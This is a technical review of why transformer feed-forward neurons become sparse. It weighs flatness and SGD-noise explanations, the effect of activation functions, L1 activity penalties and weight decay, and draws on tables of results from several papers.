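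The 2023 paper also considers how sensitive the loss is to a layer's input. This sensitivity could be low without any sparsity if the gradients lay along directions that the input weights hardly transmit. The singular values of the weight matrix measure how strongly it transmits each direction, so if they are similar in size, there are few such directions. For a random matrix with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, the largest singular value is about three times the smallest nonzero one. In a trained ViT, most of the nonzero values differed by a factor of 10 or less, and all of them by no more than about 17. T5's decoder was similar, but the values in its encoder were more spread out.

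This is weaker support than it seems. With four times as many neurons as inputs, three-quarters of the possible gradient directions have no effect on the input. Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that gradients can't lie only in those directions, since earlier layers would then learn nothing, but they leave open how residual connections change this. The term that requires the narrow spread also appears only for their modified layers, which have extra biases.

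### Moving the flat part of the activation function

With ReLU, the slope and the output are zero in the same places, so experiments on ordinary ReLU models can't show whether training favours zero slope or zero output. Peng and colleagues (2023) separated the two with an artificial activation function that is flat over an interval of width 3 and rises or falls steeply outside it. They shifted the function left or right by 1.6, so that the flat interval excluded zero, and up or down by 1.6, so that neurons in the interval output 1.6 or −1.6.

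They trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 with each of the four versions. In most layers, at least 70% of pre-activations ended up in the flat interval, wherever it was. Most neurons therefore had a nonzero output and a zero slope, so gradient sparsity remained without activation sparsity.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because the neurons should not have followed the flat interval in all four cases if training simply lowered activations or moved them towards zero. But a neuron that is in the flat interval on a given token gets no gradient from that token, so the neurons may have collected there because they got stuck, whether or not training favours flat minima. The models also included the extra biases that the researchers had added to strengthen the effect.

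### Changes to training that raise sparsity

The theory suggests ways to make a model sparser. Peng and colleagues tried three together:

- They kept the learned scale of layer normalisation at 1 or above, so that x could not become short.
- They added a separate learned bias for each token position to the feed-forward layer's input, to expose the layer to more varied gradient noise.
- They replaced ReLU with a function that is zero for negative z and z + z²/2 for positive z. Its slope grows with z, so lowering an active neuron's pre-activation also reduces its slope.

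The table combines results from both papers. Each model was trained once. Swin is an image transformer that computes attention within small windows.

| Model and data | Active, standard (%) | Active, modified (%) | Test result, standard | Test result, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | 8.7 | 5.5 | 77.35% correct | 76.77% correct |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.7 | 4.1 | 79.75% correct | 79.82% correct |
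| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 54.81% correct | 54.60% correct |
| ViT-Base, part of LAION-400M | 9.2 | 7.5 | Loss 0.984 | Loss 1.067 |
| T5-Base, C4 | 29.9 | 18.0 | Loss 4.88 | Loss 4.78 |

The changes made every model sparser, in most cases with little or no loss of performance. It is unclear how much of the added sparsity came from flatness, because one of the changes was a new activation function. Setting a lower limit on the normalisation scale seems to matter, since in earlier trials without that limit the ViT's share of active neurons fell by only about a fifth.

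Li and colleagues found that 2.7% of neurons were active in the standard T5-Base, while Peng and colleagues found 29.9% using the same main settings. The cause of this difference is unclear, but it had a much larger effect than the modifications.

Modifying an already trained T5 reduced its share of active neurons from 29.9% to 19.9%. Modifying a trained ViT raised the share from 8.7% to 10.2% and lowered accuracy to 74.46%. Ordinary fine-tuning made the ViT even denser, with 12.2% of neurons active, but hardly reduced its accuracy.

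The 2023 paper agrees with earlier work that weight decay doesn't produce activation sparsity simply by shrinking weights. Weight decay could even reduce sparsity if it shrinks the normalisation scale and so shortens x. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be why exempting that scale from decay helps. They expect an explicit L1 penalty on activations to combine well with their changes, but didn't test this.

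### Large steps as a source of noise

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, reach a similar view by studying the learning rate. With a large step size, the weights jump between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss levels off well above its minimum. The noise in SGD grows with the loss, so it remains strong throughout this phase.

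The researchers explain the effect with diagonal linear networks, in which the coefficient of each input is the product of two trainable numbers, u and v. The noise in u is proportional to v, and the noise in v to u, so when the two are equal, each step multiplies them by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average result doesn't change, but multiplying once by each factor leaves 75% of the original number, and multiplying ten times by each leaves about 6%. The gradient restores the coefficients needed to fit the data, while the others shrink towards zero.

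In a ReLU network, noise reaches a neuron's input weights only through examples on which the neuron fires. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise therefore favours neurons that fire on few examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives evidence of a related effect, that SGD with small but finite steps acts roughly like training with an extra penalty, proportional to the learning rate, on large mini-batch gradients. The flatness measure of Peng and colleagues also averages squared gradients, so the two theories overlap.

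Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this view without weight decay, on small ReLU networks and on convolutional image networks. In the last block of a DenseNet, their measure of active features was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. Test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 60% to 35%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the share of active neurons in T5. The measure counts neurons as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95, so it falls both when neurons become silent (activation sparsity) and when they become copies of each other (condensation).

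The comparison between small and large steps is also imperfect, because with small steps the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights. The high percentages may therefore partly reflect a network that had learned little. Stronger evidence is that the features became sparser the longer the large steps lasted. Noise also seems to matter, because in diagonal linear networks, large steps with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, did not generally find the sparsest solution.

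None of these networks was a transformer. In the theory, noise strength depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so large batches would weaken the effect in language models unless the step size also increases.

Noise may also reduce the number of distinct neurons. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which SGD noise pulls parameters towards zero, so that neurons vanish or become redundant.

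### What flat solutions can look like

Training can also optimise for flatness explicitly, as in sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at nearby, slightly worse weights as well as at the current ones. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that this method switches off a significant number of activations entirely. They explain the effect for a two-layer network and caution that the mechanism can be more complex in deep networks with skip connections and attention. This is direct evidence that optimising for flatness can cause sparsity, but standard training doesn't include this explicit objective.

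Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that the resulting sparsity can be harmful. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. This method can settle stably at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most 2 divided by the step size, so larger steps require flatter minima.

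A neuron can satisfy this limit by firing on very few examples. If it fires on one example in 1,000, it contributes to the average curvature a thousandth as often as a neuron that always fires, so its output weight can be about 32 times as large without making its input weights more sensitive on average. With many input dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that isolates a few examples. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, in which neurons rarely fire but have large weights, and the network fits its data in small pieces.

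In one experiment, a network trained with large steps had a mean squared error of about 1.105. Adding an L2 penalty prevented the shattering, and the error was 0.055. The researchers also proved that, in the worst case, the error of flat solutions can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) with n examples and d inputs. With nine inputs, halving this bound takes 32 times as much data. Solutions with small weights avoid this exponential dependence on d.

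Flatness and weight decay can therefore have opposite effects on firing rates. A minimum can be flat even with a large neuron if that neuron fires rarely, but the weight-decay penalty is the same however often the neuron fires. There is also no reason to expect flatness to reduce the number of neurons overall, since a shattered network can use many different neurons, each for a few examples.

### Whether flatness explains when sparsity appears

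Most of the sparsity in transformers appears early in training, long before the weights approach a minimum. The approximation that links curvature to squared gradients also requires a well-trained model, so the 2023 theory is weakest in this early period.

Peng and colleagues (2026) address this by adding a second curvature term, which makes their measure, "augmented flatness", exactly equal to the average squared gradient at any point in training. Lower values mean a flatter loss. For a ReLU layer, they obtain

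number of active neurons = augmented flatness / average of (‖x‖² gᵢ²)

where the average covers active neurons only. This equation holds for dense networks as well as sparse ones. It rearranges the gradient formula from the 30-neuron example, so by itself it can't show that flatness causes sparsity.

Their measurements count against the simplest version of the view. As a ViT trained on images, its augmented flatness rose, so the loss became less flat by this measure. The number of active neurons fell because the denominator rose faster than the augmented flatness. Peng and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the quantities behave this way. They conjecture that training aligns the weight matrices early on, using up other ways of making the loss flat and leaving sparsity as the main one.

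Noise more plausibly explains why sparsity lasts or increases after the first gradients have started it. In the DenseNets, features kept becoming sparser until the step size fell, well after the start of training. In the ViT on ImageNet, neurons became more active again late in training. Peng and colleagues suspect this happened because the normalisation scale had shrunk, but the learning rate was also falling towards zero, and the weaker noise could have had the same effect. Training a transformer with the scale fixed and the learning rate held high would help separate the two explanations.

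Sparsity could also persist without any preference for flat minima. A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from tokens on which it is inactive, so those tokens can't reactivate it directly.

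## How activation functions and direct penalties set the level of sparsity

A neuron can get stuck like this only where its activation function has zero slope. GELU and SiLU have a small slope for most negative inputs, so their neurons still receive some gradient when their output is near zero. In language models, these functions do not leave far fewer pre-activations below zero than ReLU does, so lack of gradient is probably not the main reason neurons stay off.

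### Where each function sends pre-activations

Li and colleagues trained BERT-Base with ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh in its feed-forward layers and plotted the pre-activations of the first layer. With ReLU, GELU and sigmoid (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1), the pre-activations shifted well below zero during training. With tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and equals zero only at z = 0, the pre-activations had a different distribution, the network did not become sparse, and its accuracy was significantly worse.

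The calculation behind the early-training view helps to explain this pattern. For a general activation function σ with slope σ′, and output weights that are still random, the average gradient on a pre-activation is

E[∂ℓ/∂pᵢ] = σ(pᵢ) σ′(pᵢ) E‖vᵢ‖²

Descent therefore moves each pre-activation in whichever direction brings the neuron's output closer to zero. It lowers the pre-activations of active ReLU neurons and of all sigmoid neurons. It moves tanh pre-activations towards zero from either side, so it doesn't push the whole distribution below zero. For GELU, it lowers pre-activations that are positive or below about −0.75, and raises those in between.

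Sigmoid is as flat for strongly positive inputs as for strongly negative ones, so a preference for small slopes can't by itself explain why the pre-activations went down with sigmoid. A preference for small outputs can explain the drop, and it fits the flatness view because large outputs make the loss more sensitive to a neuron's output weights.

### Five functions in the same two models

Shvetsov and colleagues compared activation functions in GPT-nano and in the image model MaxViT. Two of them are variants of ReLU that let gradients reach silent neurons. Noisy ReLU adds noise to negative pre-activations during training. The other keeps ReLU's output but computes gradients from the slope of a smooth function.

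| Activation function | GPT-nano, test loss | GPT-nano, negative pre-activations (%) | MaxViT, accuracy (%) | MaxViT, negative pre-activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.290 | 89.0 | 69.6 | 79.8 |
| Noisy ReLU | 3.287 | 89.2 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| ReLU with smooth gradients | 3.291 | 89.1 | 51.5 | 82.9 |
| GELU | 3.260 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Squared ReLU | 3.251 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 77.1 |

In GPT-nano, about 89% of pre-activations were negative with each of the first four functions, whether or not silent neurons received a gradient. This is good evidence that neurons in this model don't stay off merely because they are stuck. In MaxViT, fewer pre-activations were negative with GELU than with ReLU, but a large majority still were.

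The GELU figures do not measure activation sparsity. In a MaxViT with GELU, about 70% of pre-activations were negative but only 1.5% of outputs were exactly zero.

Squared ReLU gave the lowest loss of the five in GPT-nano, with somewhat fewer negative pre-activations, but it lost seven points of accuracy in MaxViT. It also depends heavily on normalisation. A plain network without normalisation failed to train. Its accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing, and only 8% of pre-activations were negative. The same network with RMSNorm reached 48.0% accuracy.

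Squaring also exaggerates the largest outputs. In one early layer of GPT-nano, the highest output was about 42 with ReLU and 1,055 with squared ReLU in the worst of three runs. Capping outputs at 50 removed these spikes and gave a loss of 3.236, so the spikes were unnecessary.

### Converting GELU models to ReLU

If most pre-activations in a GELU model are already negative, replacing GELU with ReLU should change little. Shvetsov and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in three trained image classifiers, then trained each for one more epoch.

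| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Zero outputs before (%) | Zero outputs after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | 70.30 | 70.15 | 1.5 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.03 | 93.05 | 8.0 | 57.8 |
| Plain network | 51.49 | 51.55 | 2.6 | 70.4 |

The share of negative pre-activations changed little during conversion from GELU to ReLU, rising from 70.5% to 74.0% in MaxViT. The GELU networks therefore already had the pattern of a sparse network, and ReLU turned their small outputs into exact zeros.

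In language models with gated layers, replacing SiLU with ReLU can slightly reduce performance. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, once with each activation function. The SiLU version averaged 47.1% on seven reasoning tasks and had a cross-entropy loss of 2.240, compared with 46.4% and 2.255 for the ReLU version.

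The loss of quality was greater in Google's Gemma-2 2B. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained variants of this model for a sixth of the usual number of steps, still about ten times as many tokens as Cetin and colleagues used. Switching from GELU to ReLU greatly reduced quality. Squared ReLU preserved more quality but didn't save enough computation. According to the same paper, careful tuning can recover most of the quality lost in a conversion to ReLU, but it makes the model less sparse. One converted Llama model with seven billion parameters still had about 25% of its neurons active.

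ReLU thus seems to do little harm in small or briefly trained models, but the Gemma-2 result is a reason not to assume the same for larger training runs.

### How much sparsity a network tolerates

Shvetsov and colleagues also forced networks to different levels of sparsity, which gave them 79 pairs of a model and a sparsity level. In GELU networks they kept only the largest outputs. In ReLU networks they shifted the pre-activations until a chosen percentage fell below zero. They then scaled the results so that the best in each series was 1 and fitted the curve

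performance = 0.978 − 0.635 s^16.72

where s is the share of outputs that are zero. The exponent is so large that sparsity has almost no effect at first and then a severe one. Shvetsov and colleagues place the drop at about 70%. By their own curve, performance is only 0.2 points (out of 100) below its starting level at 70% sparsity and 1.5 points below it at 80%, but the gap is 11 points at 90% and 27 at 95%. The average drop therefore begins nearer to 80%.

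An average curve explains only 56.5% of the variation between results, so it is of limited use here. At 95% sparsity, the plain network did no better than guessing, while the same network with a skip connection still reached 27.1% accuracy. GPT-nano's loss stayed nearly flat up to about 91% sparsity. This is above the 89% it reached on its own with ReLU, so its natural sparsity does not appear to harm it.

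GPT-nano may look more robust than it is, though, because it is scored on loss, which varies over a much narrower range than the accuracy used to score the image networks. All eight activation functions tested on GPT-nano, including the capped ones, had losses within 2% of each other. A curve could look flat on this scale even if the loss changed by as much as the difference between ReLU and GELU.

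### Why gated models need a threshold

SwiGLU neurons almost never output exactly zero, so their measured sparsity depends on the cut-off for counting a neuron as inactive. That cut-off has to apply to the product of the SiLU term and the linear term uᵢ·x, because the SiLU term alone can be misleading. A neuron with a SiLU term of −0.1 and a linear term of 20 outputs −2, while one with a SiLU term of 2 and a linear term of 0.3 outputs only 0.6.

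A fixed cut-off isn't comparable across models, because typical outputs differ in size. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative rule instead. For each token, the rule keeps the outputs with the largest absolute values until they make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If five neurons have outputs of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10. With p = 0.8 the rule keeps two neurons (60% sparsity), and with p = 0.9 it keeps three (40%).

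They then lower p until the model's average accuracy on nine tasks falls to 99% of its original value. The sparsity at that point is the model's critical sparsity. The table gives the critical sparsity of the neurons' outputs in three model families, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained (%) | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned (%) |
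|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7 | 68.8 |

Larger models usually tolerated more sparsity, but before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 3B tolerated more than the 32B version. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that the uneven proportions of the Qwen models cause such exceptions. Tolerance also varied a lot between tasks, so a cut-off that is harmless on one may do damage on another.

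When the researchers applied the rule to the SiLU or GELU term alone, models tolerated much less sparsity. The pretrained Gemma 3 27B tolerated 53.0% instead of 74.1%. We would expect this if a small SiLU or GELU term often goes with a large linear term.

Critical sparsity is not comparable with the 97% found in T5. T5's inactive neurons output zero, so skipping them changes nothing, whereas every neuron skipped in measuring critical sparsity had some output. The critical sparsity figures also depend on the method. Szatkowski and colleagues used the same p in every layer and did no retraining, and they regard their results as a lower bound.

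A few extreme outputs can also distort the rule's results. If one neuron outputs 1,000 and 9,999 others output 0.01 each, the rule with p = 0.9 keeps only the first neuron, even if the others matter to the answer. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute some unusually high sparsity figures in Gemma 3 27B to such outliers.

The same method also applies to mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 feed-forward blocks per layer. Critical sparsity within those blocks was about as high as in ordinary models, so skipping neurons could save computation beyond what routing already saves.

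### Squared ReLU in larger language models

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activation sparsity in two language models with squared ReLU. In Modded-NanoGPT, a transformer with 162 million parameters, sparsity started at about 50% and rose quickly to about 82%. Sparsity averaged 92.73% in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that combines attention and feed-forward layers with Mamba, another type of sequence layer. This figure was steady across 256 batches of text, with a lowest average of 91.76%.

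*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) also reports more than 90% zeros with squared ReLU, without needing a sparsity penalty, in Llama-type models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It cites earlier work in which squared ReLU performed about as well as GELU. GPT-nano and Modded-NanoGPT had fewer zeros (84.2% and 82%), which suggests that small models are less sparse, but the larger models also differ in training data and design.

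Madhyastha and colleagues also found that removing a fixed set of activations for every token made the loss much worse, so they had to use a router that chose different neurons for different tokens. If the model relied on the same few neurons for every token, as in layer B of the earlier example, a fixed selection should have been enough. This result helps to distinguish sparse firing from reliance on a small set of neurons.

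### How the Spark Transformer restores sparsity

The Spark Transformer has exact zeros but keeps GELU. You and colleagues replaced the gated layers of Gemma-2 2B with a layer that computes

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · GELU(T(wᵢ·x₁)) · (uᵢ·x₂)

Here x₁ is the first 1,024 entries of the token vector and x₂ is the other 1,280. The function T selects neurons in three steps:

1. It takes the scores wᵢ·x₁ of all neurons in the layer and computes their mean and standard deviation.
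2. It sets a threshold at the mean plus 1.41 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 8% of them lie above this point.
3. It subtracts the threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero.

If the scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 2, the threshold is 1.82. A score of 3 becomes 1.18, and a score of 1 becomes zero. Because GELU(0) is zero, the neuron with a score of 1 outputs zero, and the layer doesn't need to compute its uᵢ·x₂ term. The layer thus uses less than half of the input to predict which neurons it needs to compute.

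Because each wᵢ and uᵢ covers only part of x, the layer can have 13,824 neurons, about 1,106 of them active per token, with the same number of parameters that Gemma-2 uses for 9,216. Choosing exactly the top 8% of scores would require sorting, and a standard approximation made training more than ten times slower. The threshold needs only a mean and a standard deviation, so it adds very little time.

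After full training, the model's benchmark results were close to those of the original Gemma-2. They were better than the results You and colleagues got with ReLU, or by keeping the top 8% of scores before GELU without splitting the input. The researchers were surprised that the split improved quality as well as speed. In the model's attention, each token also draws on at most 256 others, and the two changes together reduced the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.5.

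In the Spark Transformer, about 8% of neurons were active throughout training. The threshold moves with the mean score, so lowering all the scores together would not deactivate more neurons. This result is therefore evidence that a good language model can run on 8% of its neurons at a time, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model.

### Penalties on activity in an image model

Researchers can penalize neuron activity instead of fixing the number of active neurons. Li and colleagues trained ViT on ImageNet-1k with an added penalty on the size of the neurons' outputs in all layers. They used an L1 penalty (absolute values) in one series and an L2 penalty in another.

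| Penalty strength | Active with L1 (%) | Accuracy with L1 (%) | Active with L2 (%) | Accuracy with L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 74.85 | 5.67 | 74.85 |
| 0.001 | 5.39 | 75.03 | 5.65 | 74.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.52 | 74.98 | 5.22 | 75.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.34 | 74.55 | 4.43 | 74.67 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 73.21 | 3.08 | 74.49 |

The L1 penalty could remove more than two-thirds of the remaining activity while reducing accuracy by 1.6 points. When around 3% of neurons were active, the two penalties were about equally accurate, so L1 has no clear advantage on clean images.

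With random noise added to the images, accuracy was 39.5% without a penalty, 40.5% with an L2 penalty of 0.1, and 42.8% with an L1 penalty of 0.01. The two penalties gave similar sparsity. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing small outputs matters more for robustness than shrinking large ones.

The L2 penalty produces zeros because training can change a neuron's outputs only by changing its weights, which are the same for every token. If the penalty acted on a single number independently, it would only shrink it. Suppose a neuron has pre-activations of 3 and 0.1 on two tokens with similar vectors. The penalty's gradient comes mostly from the output of 3. The resulting change in the input weights lowers both pre-activations by a similar amount, and the smaller one falls below zero, so the neuron outputs zero on that token.

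### From 911 active neurons to 29

Cetin and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the loss of language models with gated ReLU layers. The penalty was the average absolute output over all layers, tokens and neurons, multiplied by a coefficient. The rest of the training setup was standard, including AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons per layer. Without the penalty, 911 (16%) were active on an average token. A coefficient of 0.00002 reduced that to 29 (0.5%), while average task accuracy went from 46.4% to 46.2%. Accuracy fell to 44.8% with a coefficient of 0.00003, and at 0.0001 an average layer had less than one active neuron per token.

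The recommended coefficient of 0.00002 also worked at other model sizes. Accuracy was unchanged at 40.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and fell from 49.1% to 48.8% with 2 billion. The larger model had fewer active neurons, 24 compared with 39 in the smaller one.

Cetin and colleagues slightly understate the effect on quality when they call it negligible. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297, an increase nearly three times the gap between ReLU and SiLU in the same model. Seven multiple-choice tasks may be too coarse to detect it.

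The number of active neurons also varied widely between tokens, around the average of 29. In many layers, the highest count for a single token was more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses and words like "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. The first tokens of a passage, which have little context, also activated far more neurons than later ones.

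### Dead neurons under an activity penalty

With the recommended coefficient, more than 30% of neurons were dead on average across layers. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during a whole training step of about a million tokens. Most of these neurons died within about the first 1,000 steps, and stronger penalties killed more.

Two remedies each almost eliminated dead neurons. The first was to train for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then raise the penalty gradually over the next 5,000. The second was to mix a little random noise into the gate weights (wᵢ) of dead neurons after every step, while shrinking their old values by 10%.

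| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | L1 coefficient | Active neurons per token | Task accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 46.4 | 2.255 |
| Constant penalty | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2 | 2.297 |
| Constant penalty, dead neurons revived | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.6 | 2.298 |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | 45.9 | 2.293 |

Reviving dead neurons left the number active per token at 29, so a model can have equally few active neurons per token whether or not a third of its neurons are dead. Even in the model with dead neurons, most could still be in use. If 30% of the 5,632 are dead, about 3,940 remain, and each fires on about 0.7% of tokens on average.

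The delayed penalty was much less effective. Although its coefficient was 15 times as large, 108 neurons remained active, and the number was still growing late in training. Consistent with the early-training view, sparsity seems easier to establish before neurons have become useful than afterwards.

### What the penalties act on

For a ReLU layer without gates, the two kinds of penalty charge neuron i

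μ · average over tokens of σ(wᵢ·x)  and  (λ/2)(‖wᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²)

where μ is the strength of the L1 penalty on outputs and λ that of weight decay. The L1 cost depends on how often the neuron fires and how strongly. If two neurons have weights of the same length and similar outputs when active, but one fires on 50% of tokens and the other on 1%, the first costs 50 times as much. Weight decay charges them the same. An activity penalty therefore directly favours neurons that fire rarely, while weight decay can affect firing rates only indirectly, through the solutions it leads to.

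The activity penalty ignores the output weights, so rescaling a neuron's weights can lower it. If a neuron's input and output weights both have length 2, halving the input weights and doubling the output weights leaves its contribution unchanged but halves its L1 penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without silencing the neuron on any token. Weight decay limits this rescaling, because half the sum of the squared lengths rises from 4 to 8.5 in the first step. The low neuron counts that Cetin and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the weight decay in their recipe.

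A single ReLU neuron also always has a lower total penalty than copies of it when weight decay is combined with a direct penalty on activations. Under weight decay alone, splitting the neuron into two copies with half the effect each adds no penalty. For example, a neuron with input and output weights of length 2 has a squared-weight total of 8. Two copies with input and output weights of length √2 have the same total, but their summed activations are 1.41 times as large. Giving each copy input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2 keeps the summed activations equal to the original neuron's, but raises the squared-weight total to 10.

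Once a neuron stops firing, its output is zero, so the activity penalty no longer affects it, but weight decay keeps shrinking its weights. The two also differ under AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the activity penalty but not the weight decay.

Cetin and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without the L1 penalty, so penalising activity caused the fall from 911 active neurons to 29. Their runs don't show whether the model would have had more or fewer than 911 active neurons without weight decay.

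## Whether weight decay makes transformer activations sparse

The direct way to test whether weight decay causes activation sparsity is to train the same ReLU transformer with several strengths of decay and count the active neurons in each version. No one appears to have published this experiment. The available evidence comes from models trained without decay, sweeps of decay strength that measured other quantities, and a recurrent network. It suggests that transformers don't need weight decay to become sparse, but it doesn't show whether decay increases or decreases sparsity.

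### Shrinking a neuron doesn't silence it

A ReLU neuron with input weights w and bias b fires when w·x + b is positive. If decay multiplies both w and b by a positive number c, the pre-activation becomes c(w·x + b), which has the same sign. Repeated decay therefore shrinks the output without changing which tokens the neuron fires on.

Decay can therefore affect a neuron's firing only indirectly, by changing the direction of w, the relative sizes of w and b, or the rest of training, including the token vectors that reach the neuron.

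The decay step in AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so it doesn't change the direction of a neuron's input weight vector w. An L2 penalty under Adam can change that direction because it shrinks some weights faster than others. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 1 and −0.9, and a token has the value 1 in both entries. The pre-activation is 0.1. Halving both weights reduces it to 0.05, which is still positive. But if the penalty shrinks only the first weight, from 1 to 0.8, the pre-activation becomes −0.1 and the neuron doesn't activate on that token.

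### When the bias doesn't decay

Some training recipes exempt biases from decay, so w shrinks while b stays the same. If r is the length of w and u is its direction, the neuron fires when u·x is greater than −b/r. As r shrinks, this threshold moves away from zero, so the neuron fires less often if b is negative and more often if b is positive. The table shows how often a neuron fires if u·x follows a standard normal distribution across tokens.

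| Length of w | Fires with b = −0.5 (%) | Fires with b = 0.5 (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 50 |
| 0.125 | 0.003 | 99.997 | 50 |

Decay makes a neuron with a negative bias fire less and less often, and makes one with a positive bias fire on nearly every token. If a layer has equal numbers of both, its activation sparsity stays at 50% while the layer goes from resembling layer A of the earlier example to resembling layer B, in which some neurons always fire and the rest never do. Decay would raise activation sparsity in this way only if most biases were negative.

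Normalisation limits the length of x, so a neuron with a negative bias can eventually die. A normalised vector with 768 entries has a length of about 27.7, and u·x can't exceed that. With b = −0.5, the neuron is inactive on every token once r falls below 0.018. In a real training run, the gradient would also change the bias, which could strengthen or cancel the effect. Many current models have no biases in their feed-forward layers, so their neurons can't die this way.

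### A recurrent network in which decay reduced sparsity

One experiment varied weight decay separately for weights and biases and measured activity, though not in a transformer. In *Activity Sparsity Complements Weight Sparsity for Efficient RNN Inference*, Mukherji, Schöne and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent language model with AdamW on Wikipedia text. Each unit in this model outputs its internal state if that state reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise.

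More weight decay made activations less sparse. Decay on the weights had a strong effect, while decay on the biases had a limited one. The model predicted text best with a decay of about 0.14, so increasing decay up to that point improved performance but reduced sparsity.

Mukherji and colleagues found that both weights and biases tended to be negative, which kept the units below their thresholds. Stronger decay concentrated the weights around zero and so weakened this effect. Their explanation covers only the average pre-activation. Shrinking all the weights uniformly also narrows the spread of pre-activations, which would make units fire less often if the threshold is fixed and positive. Decay probably changed something besides the overall size of the weights.

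The result doesn't directly apply to ReLU transformers, where the threshold is zero and many neurons have no bias. But it shows that more weight decay can lead to denser activity, even in a model that becomes sparse by itself.

### Smaller weights turn faster

Weight decay also affects how quickly neurons change direction. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, regardless of the weight's size, so the same step turns a short weight vector further than a long one.

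Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, calculate how large weights remain when decay acts against random gradients. We can adapt the calculation to AdamW by treating its steps as independent noise of size η. With a decay coefficient λ, each step changes the average squared weight M to

(1 − ηλ)²M + η²

M stops changing near η/(2λ), so the size of a typical weight is √(η/(2λ)). With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that size is 0.039, and one step changes the weight by about 0.8%. Raising λ to 0.4 halves the size to 0.019 and doubles the change per step to about 1.5%. These figures are only a guide because real gradients aren't pure noise.

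More decay therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate. Higher learning rates made Li and colleagues' small networks sparser and increased the drift that Shvetsov and colleagues measured, so decay could make transformer activations sparser even if the L1-type penalty removes no neurons.

### Sparse activations without weight decay

GPT-nano became sparse without weight decay, and T5 is probably a more extreme example. In their training recipe for T5, Li and colleagues list dropout of 0.1 (randomly zeroing a tenth of the values during training), the Adafactor optimiser, and 100,000 steps on batches of 256 passages, but not weight decay.

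The omission is weak evidence, but the source code of T5X (2023), the library they used, also suggests that they trained without weight decay. Its version of Adafactor applies weight decay only if the user sets a rate. The decay_rate setting, which defaults to 0.8, controls how quickly the optimiser discounts old squared gradients, not weight decay. Unless Li and colleagues set a weight decay rate without reporting it, they trained T5 without weight decay, and only 2.7% of its neurons were active afterwards.

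T5 is weaker evidence against the idea that decay works by making neurons' weights change direction faster. Adafactor in T5X normally multiplies each step by the typical size of the weights, so the relative change doesn't depend on their size. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for the first 10,000 steps, so each step could change a weight matrix by up to 1%, about as much as in the AdamW example with a decay of 0.1. Sparsity therefore doesn't require a penalty on weights, but it may still depend on large relative steps, which weight decay helps to maintain under AdamW.

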